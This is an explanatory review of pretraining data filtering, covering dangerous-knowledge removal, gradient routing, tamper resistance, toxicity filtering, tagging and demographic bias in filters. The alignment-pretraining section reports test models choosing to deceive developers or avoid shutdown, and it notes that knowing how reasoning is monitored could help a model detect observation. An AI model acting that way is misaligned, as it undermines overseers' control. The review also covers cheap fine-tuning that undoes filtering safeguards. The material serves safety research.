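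Until 2026 there was little public evidence on how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and found that performance on the subjects they kept stayed close to the unfiltered model's. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights.

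Filtered models can improve with size even as they fall further behind unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their models ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation with laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for filtered ones. For someone worried about misuse, a filtered model's absolute performance matters more than how far it trails an unfiltered one.

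AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, explains that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training corpus and the tasks used for reinforcement learning. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, but it still beat its predecessor. Security is hard to isolate because finding flaws draws on the general programming skill that Moonshot wanted to keep.

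The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a handful in its prompt. They call for scaling studies on models with more than 7 billion weights.

### Models of proteins and genomes

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein language model, for example, takes amino acids as its tokens and learns to predict missing ones. These models are useful for designing medicines, but they could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Developers typically release the weights, so data filtering is one of the few safeguards available. Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and that the open version of the protein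 model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

Protein data is much easier to filter than web data, because public databases already record which organism each sequence comes from. Maiwald and colleagues compared filters of different breadth. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the entries, with almost no effect on how well the models predicted non-viral proteins. It removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest filter, but harmed the 650-million-weight model's modelling of viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

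The damage from filtering varied widely between virus families. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models had learned best. The mutation test showed almost no loss for some other families. A claim that a model "lacks viral capabilities" therefore needs results for each family of concern, not just an average.

The removal of dangerous knowledge also needs to be tested in more than one way. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests, before and after fine-tuning, of Evo 2's ability to model viral sequences and predict mutation effects and virulence. Some of these tests examine the model's internal representations as well as its outputs, since a model may hold information that its ordinary outputs don't reveal.

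### Confining knowledge instead of excluding it

Filtering fails when the labels are wrong, because the model still learns from any dangerous document the classifier misses. Gradient routing is an alternative that tolerates some of these mistakes. The developer reserves a small set of weights for the dangerous subject and updates only those weights when training on documents labeled as covering it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of the subject and leave the rest of the model mostly intact.

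The method tolerates missed documents because of absorption. Once the reserved weights have begun to handle a subject, unlabelled documents on that subject tend to adjust them more than the other weights. Shilov and colleagues demonstrated this with an improved version of the method, using children's stories in English and Spanish and treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish recovered quickly once the filter missed a few Spanish stories. With gradient routing, it recovered much more slowly, though the model's English was somewhat worse than with filtering.

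They also removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from a real classifier. At the same performance on other subjects, their method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did. Training needed about 6% more compute to reach a given level of general knowledge.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once by giving an 800-million-parameter model a separate module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module removed about as much knowledge of its subject as filtering would have. One training run thus produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering. A developer could give the virology module only to vetted scientists, or leave it out of a public release. When only some of the dangerous documents were labeled, the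 method removed far more of the targeted knowledge than filtering did.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) had less success with a similar method, which it used to isolate passages that a model had memorised through repetition. The model's general ability suffered even before the researchers removed the reserved weights, and removing them did more damage the longer the model had trained. Memorised passages may be harder to separate than virology because they can come from any subject, but the result shows that confining knowledge to certain weights doesn't guarantee that it can be removed without harming the model's other abilities.

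Two recent variants avoid training from scratch or deleting anything. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) works with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. The method adds new sub-networks and trains them on the hazardous text. It also trains the original sub-networks to work without the new ones, so that the hazardous knowledge in the originals decays. The developer can then detach the new sub-networks.

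*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that keeps the dangerous knowledge but trains the model to use it only after a special marker and to refuse otherwise. The developer's software inserts the marker where users can't write. This may suit a hosted model, but it offers little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs one can insert the marker.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

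Studies of tamper resistance report very different amounts of further training, partly because they define recovery differently.

| Study | Model | Subject removed | Measure of recovery | Further training needed to undo filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Biothreat proxies | Score on expert questions | More than 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights | Biology | Loss on biology articles | 85–92 million tokens |
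| *DETER* | 1 billion weights | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion weights | Viral proteins | Loss on viral proteins | Under 1.4 billion tokens |

The low figure from *DETER*, 100,000 tokens, is only about the length of a novel. The model had trained on educational web pages, so part of its quick recovery was probably adjustment to the style of medical papers. Anyone judging a claim of tamper resistance should therefore ask whether the test for recovery measured knowledge of facts or only how well the model predicted a certain kind of text.

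The same study found that adding suppression to filtering took about twenty times as many tokens to undo as filtering alone, or 2.09 million. In the smallest model, it took only about three times as many. But when the researchers fine-tuned for longer, this advantage disappeared on medical questions, where the suppressed model did no worse than one trained with token filtering.

All of these amounts cost little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. That run did not fully restore the lost knowledge, but ten times as much training would still cost about $500. For their own largest protein model, fully recovering language modelling cost $47–79 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

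These prices exclude the work of finding suitable text and the skill needed to run the training. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, but a good collection of documents on weapons may be much harder to assemble. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well. In their tests, filtering out some viral families had little effect on how well the models learned the others, which implies that the models needed data on a family to learn it well.

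### Does filtering still matter if models can search and reason?

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has explained why the company chose not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific information had relatively small effects, which fits the one-third reduction that Chen and colleagues measured. Removing enough to make a model unhelpful for weapons work would probably have removed a very broad range of chemistry and biology, making the model much less useful to scientists. Wei also expects filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with search tools. Anthropic instead relies mainly on classifiers that screen requests and answers.

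Other critics go further, arguing that even a perfect filter can't stop a model from looking up the information removed from its training data. To prevent that, the developer must monitor the model or train it not to help. If those safeguards work against information the model looks up, they should also work against information it learned in training, so filtering adds nothing.

This argument is reasonable for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, if the monitoring is reliable. It fails for open-weight models, which the developer can't monitor. Even for hosted models, monitoring sometimes misses misuse, and a filtered model would reveal less when that happens.

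Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Wei's account left out much of the detail needed to judge it. Wei did not say how carefully Anthropic had built its filter, whether its tests resembled textbook questions or practical work, or whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In O'Brien's experience, substituting general biology documents prevented most of the loss in benign knowledge.

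O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid the harm to science. A developer could train one model for the general public on filtered data, then train a copy for registered specialists on the removed material. Rathi and Radford made a similar proposal and argued that adding the material back would be reasonably efficient for a developer. Roland and colleagues' modules would achieve much the same result in a single training run.

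It is less clear whether a model can reason its way to missing facts. Critics argue that a capable enough model could, because people once worked out every dangerous technology from more basic knowledge. But people also needed experiments, whose results are often impossible to deduce. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model only on mutation data from non-viral proteins, it made up 63% of its original shortfall on viral ones, so permitted data can partly replace what a filter removes. It still trailed an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning. The language models in these filtering experiments were too weak to show whether a leading model could reconstruct a removed subject by reasoning about it.

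Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would help even if a model could derive the removed knowledge by reasoning. A model that has memorized a dangerous procedure can output it in a few words, while one that has to derive it must reason at length. If the developer can read that reasoning, a monitoring system has much more evidence to use. This benefit, too, is limited to models that the developer hosts.

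O'Brien has since become more doubtful about open-weight models. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* argued that a filtered model with a search tool would add little danger, because a person could use the same tool directly. By autumn 2026, O'Brien thought that argument belonged to the chatbot era and worried that the paper had been too optimistic. Models now work as agents that can carry out long tasks, so they can add a great deal to what a person could do with the same documents. O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and wants their developers to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material it is given. Filtering documents by subject does little to prevent such reasoning, because an agent's skill in reading papers, planning and correcting its mistakes comes from the rest of the corpus.

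## Removing toxic and harmful text

Developers filter out insults, threats and encouragement to violence to make a model less likely to write abuse or help a user who wants to hurt someone. Filtering out text about pathogens, by contrast, deprives a model of facts that are hard to learn elsewhere. A model doesn't need rare facts to be abusive, because it can form insults from ordinary words.

Whether this filtering helps depends partly on whether researchers test the model before or after safety training. A base model trained on cleaner text writes less abuse, but most people never use a base model. Reflection, for example, filtered its corpus, trained a separate copy of its model on safety principles, then trained the final model to imitate both that copy and a more capable one. The most useful comparison is therefore between filtered and unfiltered models that have all had safety training,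 and in some experiments the filtered ones did worse.

### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion weights each on different selections from two public corpora. One was C4, a cleaned copy of web pages that Common Crawl captured in 2019, and the other was the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources. To filter out toxic text, they removed documents that the Perspective API scored above various thresholds.

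They then measured how often each model continued a prompt with text that the Perspective API rated as toxic, and how well it labeled offensive or hateful text after fine-tuning. The strictest filter removed 39% of C4 and reduced toxic generation by an average of 52% relative to a model trained on the whole corpus. Identification of toxic text got only 5% worse on average, but most of the loss was on the hardest tests. On one set of examples that people had written to fool hate-speech classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Question answering also got 2.7% worse, perhaps because the model had less text to learn from.

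Removing the least toxic 8% of C4 had the opposite effect to removing toxic text. The resulting model was the best at identifying toxicity, but it also generated 16% more toxic text.

The type of filter also affected toxic generation. A blocklist of offensive words removed 21% of C4 and reduced toxic generation by 26%. A Perspective API threshold removed 24% and reduced it by 35%, and both filters weakened the model's ability to identify toxic text by the same amount. Toxic generation rose when Longpre and colleagues used a quality filter, which removed the text that least resembled Wikipedia and books. Books were among the highest-quality sources in the Pile, and they were also the most toxic.

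The drop in toxic generation may be somewhat overstated, because Longpre and colleagues used the Perspective API both to choose which documents to remove and to score the output. Their models also had no safety training. They expected later methods to control toxic output, and advised developers to prioritize recognition of toxic text during pretraining.

### Can toxic text make a model easier to control?

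Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to training data. They trained models with 1 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text the same and varied 4chan's share of the corpus from zero to a quarter.

Their reasoning concerns how models represent concepts. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as toxicity. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

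Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

Entanglement is how much a concept's direction in a model's internal activity overlaps with the directions of other concepts. The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If a model's direction for toxicity overlaps with its direction for informal speech, suppressing toxicity will also damage its informal speech. In a toy model, a concept with few training examples was heavily entangled, and adding examples reduced the overlap. In real language models, simple classifiers that used only the internal activity detected toxicity slightly more accurately when the training corpus included 4chan.

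Base models trained on some 4chan data wrote more toxic text than those trained on none, as expected. But after Li and colleagues applied methods for reducing toxicity, the models trained on some 4chan data wrote less toxic text than the others. One of these methods was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about 13 demographic groups.

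| Method applied after pretraining | Clean corpus | Corpus with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model's advantage was large with steering and preference training, but very small with supervised fine-tuning. The last row exaggerates this advantage, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general text prediction more than the clean model's. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering, since their losses were close (2.85 and 2.88). The 4chan model's toxicity score was still much lower, at 8.2.

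The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Li and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that would make the models produce harmful text. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one. That gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

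The result undermines the assumption that removing all toxic text is the cautious choice, but it does not justify adding 4chan to a corpus. C4 and 4chan are close to opposite extremes, and a typical web crawl already contains some abuse, possibly enough for a large model to learn the concept. With steering, the benefit peaked at 10% 4chan and then shrank, and Li and colleagues say developers need to find the right share by experiment.

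### Filtered models after safety training

*Safety Pretraining* measured how filtering affects a model's refusals instead of its toxic language. The researchers scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of that text. After the same safety training, all the models complied with almost none of the harmful requests.

The models appeared equally safe straight after safety training, and differed only after another round of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems with no harmful content. The model pretrained on unfiltered text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model pretrained only on text with a harm score of 0. The researchers suggest that a model with no exposure to unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

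O'Brien and colleagues attacked two models from the same project, one trained on filtered data and one not. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Circuit breaking, which further training had quickly undone in the biology experiments, worked well here.

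These two sets of results come from the same data and the same small models, so they are not fully independent. But both indicate that filtering out harmful text gives little lasting protection on its own.

### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering gave lasting protection against biothreat knowledge but not against harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, and fails for behavioural tendencies, which don't require precise knowledge. Their explanation is still a hypothesis.

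A filter can find most of the documents that describe a particular laboratory technique, but rudeness is harder to filter out because a model can learn it from novels, court records and arguments about football. Willingness to comply with requests is even harder to filter out, since developers deliberately train chat models to do what users ask.

The hypothesis may also help explain a puzzle about refusals. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models trained without medical tokens could still learn to refuse health questions, apparently by using unfamiliar words as a cue. That cue would be much less useful for recognizing abuse, because most abusive messages consist of familiar words.

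Other findings don't fit the hypothesis in its simplest form. Writing toxic text is a propensity, and the strictest filter in Longpre and colleagues' study halved it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering the training data to reduce discussion of AI made a model less likely to choose harmful actions when playing an AI assistant. Filtering can clearly affect what a base model tends to do, but it is less certain that the effect survives safety training followed by an attack.

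Removing knowledge also has limits, because a model may infer what the filter took out. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using invented facts about drugs and their effects. They removed all text that started from a harmful effect and named a drug to cause it, but kept text that started from a drug and listed its harmful effects, since patients need to know about those. A model with 135 million weights could still work backwards from effect to drug. It gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when an attacker supplied the first word of the response, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

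Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, studied an image generator rather than a language model. When 9.6% of its training images were unsafe, 26.4% of its outputs were unsafe, compared with 16.6% when none of the training images were. The difference appeared only with prompts designed to elicit unsafe images. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data.

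None of these studies tested the hypothesis directly, which would mean removing both a body of facts and a type of behaviour from one corpus, then attacking the resulting models in the same way. The biology experiments used larger models and mostly multiple-choice questions, while the experiments on toxicity and refusals graded what the models wrote. Some of the apparent difference between knowledge and propensities could come from those choices of model and test. For now, a developer who has shown that a filter removes a technical subject shouldn't assume that a similar filter will make the model refuse harmful requests.

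### Rewriting harmful text

If a model needs some exposure to harmful material, its developer can still choose how to present that material. *Safety Pretraining* used a small language model to rewrite moderately harmful pages with added context, producing about 100 billion tokens. For the most harmful pages, the model wrote conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. It also turned these conversations into articles about the ethics of the subject, which the researchers call moral education.

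They added these materials one at a time and repeated the test that follows fine-tuning on mathematics.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |

Each row builds on the one before, so the table doesn't show how well refusals or moral education would work alone. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models trained with these additions did about as well as one trained on raw web text.

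Rewriting can lose information, however. One example in the paper starts with a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child that lynching was a painful part of the country's history and had to do with racism. The part of the conversation printed in the paper mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. A developer who rewrites pages to preserve historical facts should check whether a sample of the rewrites keeps the names, dates and places.

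Rewriting also failed in the artificial world of *Beyond Safe Data*. The model trained on rewritten text gave harmful answers 43.0% of the time when the attacker supplied the first word and 62.0% of the time after harmless fine-tuning, both worse than with filtering. The rewriting used a crude template that described the harmful effect as dangerous. This warning leaves the underlying fact in the text, which may be acceptable for a history page but not for instructions.

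### Tags, scores and running verdicts

For the final version of its model, *Safety Pretraining* also tagged harmful passages by inserting a special marker at about 5% of the positions in the text. The model learned to predict the marker near harmful content. When the model generates an answer, the software keeps several candidate continuations and discards the half in which the marker is most probable as the next token. With this procedure, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with after fine-tuning on mathematics fell from 20.0% to about 8%.

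Adding the marker only during fine-tuning worked much less well, leaving the share at about 30%. The protection also depends on the special procedure for generating answers, which anyone running an open-weight model can skip.

Korbak and colleagues had tried a related method in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). A scoring model rates the training text, and a marker before each passage shows whether its rating was good or bad. Starting a response with the "good" marker steers the language model towards better-rated text. *Safety Pretraining* reports that this method made models with about 100 million weights less toxic than fine-tuning did.

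Li, Chen and colleagues tested two similar methods that label each training sentence with its toxicity. On ToxiGen, the labels roughly halved the toxicity score, from 41.4 to 22.0 with one method and 19.0 with the other. On a second set of prompts, unfinished sentences that tend to provoke toxic continuations, the score fell only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 respectively. A claim that tagging halves toxicity may therefore depend on which prompts the developer chose.

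*Beyond Safe Data* proposes a more elaborate form of labelling. A small classifier assesses the safety of each stretch of about 100 words in the corpus, and the developer inserts the resulting label into the text. The model learns to produce such labels as it writes and to stop after an "unsafe" one. In the artificial world, this reduced the share of harmful answers to 7.6% when the attacker supplied the first word and 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning, with no loss of accuracy on safe questions. The researchers also trained a model of 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real web text. It resisted attacks better than the *Safety Pretraining* model, but the two had different training data, so the labelling method may not explain the whole difference.

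### Changing how the corpus portrays AI

Web text contains a lot of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A chat model plays the part of an AI assistant, so it might learn from this material how such an assistant behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training four models of 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

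In 4,174 short scenarios, language models chose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time in the main set of scenarios. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data reduced this to 31%.

Adding good examples worked better than removing text. Language models wrote millions of documents, including news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and acts well. These documents made up only about 1% of the training tokens but reduced misaligned choices to 9%. Documents in which the AI system acts badly raised the figure to 51%. Combining the good examples with filtering did about as well as the good examples alone.

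The main test favoured training on the synthetic documents, because they described situations similar to those in the questions. The researchers therefore set aside 1,503 further questions for which they wrote no documents. On these, the good examples reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, and filtering reduced them to 22%. With the bad examples, the rate stayed at 40%.

The difference also survived fine-tuning. Given a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model pretrained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to target with fine-tuning, much as Li, Chen and colleagues found with toxicity.

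Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, and scores on some tests fell further. When the researchers added the documents throughout pretraining, scores on an easy science test fell from 85% to 74%, and scores on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. They trained each model only once, so some of these drops may be random variation.

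Choosing between two written options is also very different from carrying out a long task with real tools, which these models were too weak to attempt. Their fine-tuning did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers use. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, a known problem in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it behave badly much more generally.

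The researchers still see a use for filtering. Detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, for instance, could help a model work out when someone is watching. Filtering them out is closer to removing precise knowledge than to changing how the model tends to behave.

### When to introduce the safety data

A developer can mix in rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start of pretraining or wait until later. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices using the *Safety Pretraining* data and models of the same size, each with a budget of 600 billion tokens. One model received the safety data from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the budget, and another trained only on safe text throughout.

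When answers were generated in the ordinary way, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest base and chat models. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. Among the base models, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. Several of the researchers had also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, so this is a useful check on the earlier result but not an independent replication.

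The procedure that discards answers likely to contain the harm marker, by contrast, generally worked best when tagging began at the start of pretraining, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant. Against automatically optimised attack prompts, however, starting 20% or 60% of the way through was again better.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before safety data can have a deep effect, but they did not test this. An earlier start also meant more safety data, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from that of quantity. However, more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, so timing probably has some effect of its own.

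Strict filtering also seems to have reduced the models' general knowledge somewhat. The model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model given rewritten pages and other safety data from the start. Their average scores across all seven ability tests were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%.

*Alignment Pretraining* also found that safety data can work when added late in training. After fine-tuning, models that had received the good examples throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time. The rate was 15.2% for models that received them only in the final 1% of base-model training and saw about a tenth as much synthetic text. A developer can therefore try this method on an existing base model at a small fraction of the cost of a new pretraining run.

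## Whose writing the filters remove

Filters make more mistakes on some people's online writing than on others'. A developer can check for this before training a model by comparing the text that enters a filter with the text that leaves it.

Let π_g be the share of a group's documents that are harmful, r_g the filter's recall on those documents and f_g its false positive rate on the rest. The share of the group's documents that the filter removes is then

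R_g = r_g π_g + f_g(1 − π_g).

A filter may remove a larger share of one group's documents because they contain more harmful material or because it wrongly removes more of that group's harmless documents. Most published audits report removal rates or something close to them, so they can show a gap but not how much of it is error. The meaning of a removal rate also depends on whether "a group's documents" are texts that its members wrote or texts that mention them. A pornographic page can mention lesbians even if no lesbian wrote any of it.

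### Identity words and blocklists

The blocklist behind C4, the cleaned web corpus that Longpre and colleagues used, began as a list of words that a search engine should not suggest as people typed. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, and a single match removes the whole document. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. They grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by subject and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

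Filtering was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed documents, the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless, including some about same-sex marriage. The sample is small, and most of the documents in it were offensive or sexual.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated each document's dialect, using software trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists to filter web text.

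In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later used the same software on C4. Their counts imply that the list removed 37% of the documents classed as African American English, compared with about 8% of all documents. But when three native speakers read a sample, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents to which the software gave a probability above 50%, and in only 23% of those with the highest probabilities. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% is therefore a removal rate for pages that the software classed as African American English, many of which were probably something else.

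### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Members of a targeted group sometimes use a slur among themselves without contempt, which linguists call reclaiming it. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested how software handles this in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They turned tweets by non-binary people into 109 templates and inserted eight slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the texts twice, first assuming that the author belonged to the targeted group and then assuming that the author did not. The annotators called 15.5% of the texts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second. The words are the same in both cases, and a web filter rarely has any information about the author.

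The researchers tested five models, including the Perspective API and Detoxify, another common toxicity classifier. On texts by members of the targeted group, no model's precision exceeded 40%. Precision fell to 8% for Perspective and 4% for Detoxify on texts that made the author's membership obvious, for instance by using the word "us". The test disadvantaged Detoxify in particular, because the researchers had chosen tweets that it rated as highly toxic.

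Toxicity classifiers can also flag harmless slang that contains no slurs. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 sentences containing queer slang, mostly from the discussion site Reddit, and kept only those that annotators judged harmless. The toxicity classifier used for Dolma, an open training corpus, still flagged 7.81% of them, and a version of HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier, flagged 31.16%. Reclaimed slurs received the highest scores, but so did some sentences with expressions such as "throw shade" and "drag family", long associated with Black and Latino drag performers.

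### What counts as quality

Quality filters remove far more text than toxicity filters do. OpenAI trained the quality filter for GPT-3, an early large model, to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and ran it on articles from US high-school newspapers. Their full collection held 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools.

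Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, received higher scores, but each effect was modest. Other things being equal, a school in an entirely urban county scored about 7 points out of 100 higher than one in an entirely rural county, and doubling local home values added one point. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered more: opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points. The scores also had little to do with accuracy, since articles from unreliable news sites scored as high as those from reliable ones.

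In a larger study, *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found the same dependence on subject. They collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, then tested ten quality and language filters on other pages from the same sites. Discarding the tenth of pages that a GPT-3-style filter scored lowest removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents' pages. Filters trained on Reddit's links gave high scores to news and software. Nearly every filter removed more of the organisations' pages than of the individuals' pages, although the researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can pay for editing.

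Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on pages from a lightly filtered web corpus. Thirteen gave lower scores to pages classed as African American English than to pages classed as White-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so a curator can't predict a filter's effect on a dialect from its training sources alone. Some of the gap may come from page length, since the African American English pages were about a third shorter on average. Longer pages scored higher under the GPT-3-style filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt and under most of the filters that Lucy and colleagues tested.

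Filtering may help explain why African American English is so rare in finished corpora. By the software's count, it made up 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered corpus and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than song lyrics or tweets, but such transcripts are scarce online, so a developer who wants everyday examples of the dialect may have to find new sources as well as change the filters.

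### English that software doesn't recognise

Language identification can remove English pages from an English corpus. Lucy and colleagues tested four identifiers and found that one was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from East Asian websites as pages from northern European websites. Part of the difference came from subject matter, because many East Asian sites listed industrial products. But Asian sites still scored lower after the researchers accounted for subject and length.

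The researchers read the rejected passages and found two causes for the rejections. The software sometimes misclassified English as another language when a passage contained many foreign names of people, places or products. Other pages mixed languages or repeated the same text in translation. The true effect is probably larger, because the study included only pages that one identifier had already rated as more likely English than not.

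### The 2026 audit

The earlier audits each looked at one list, one dialect or one kind of filter. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared several systems on the same 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive. They picked out sentences that mention a person's gender or origin. Some contained a nationality or a word for a gender identity. Others named a person whose gender and birthplace the researchers could look up in Wikidata, a public database.

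They ran four pretraining filters: the C4 blocklist (mostly sexual vocabulary), HateBase (a list of slurs), the Dolma classifier and HateBERT. They also ran three guardrails, models that screen requests and answers once a system is in use. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each filter and guardrail flagged, broken down by whom the sentences mention.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central Americans |
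|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-vocabulary blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Slur blocklist | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

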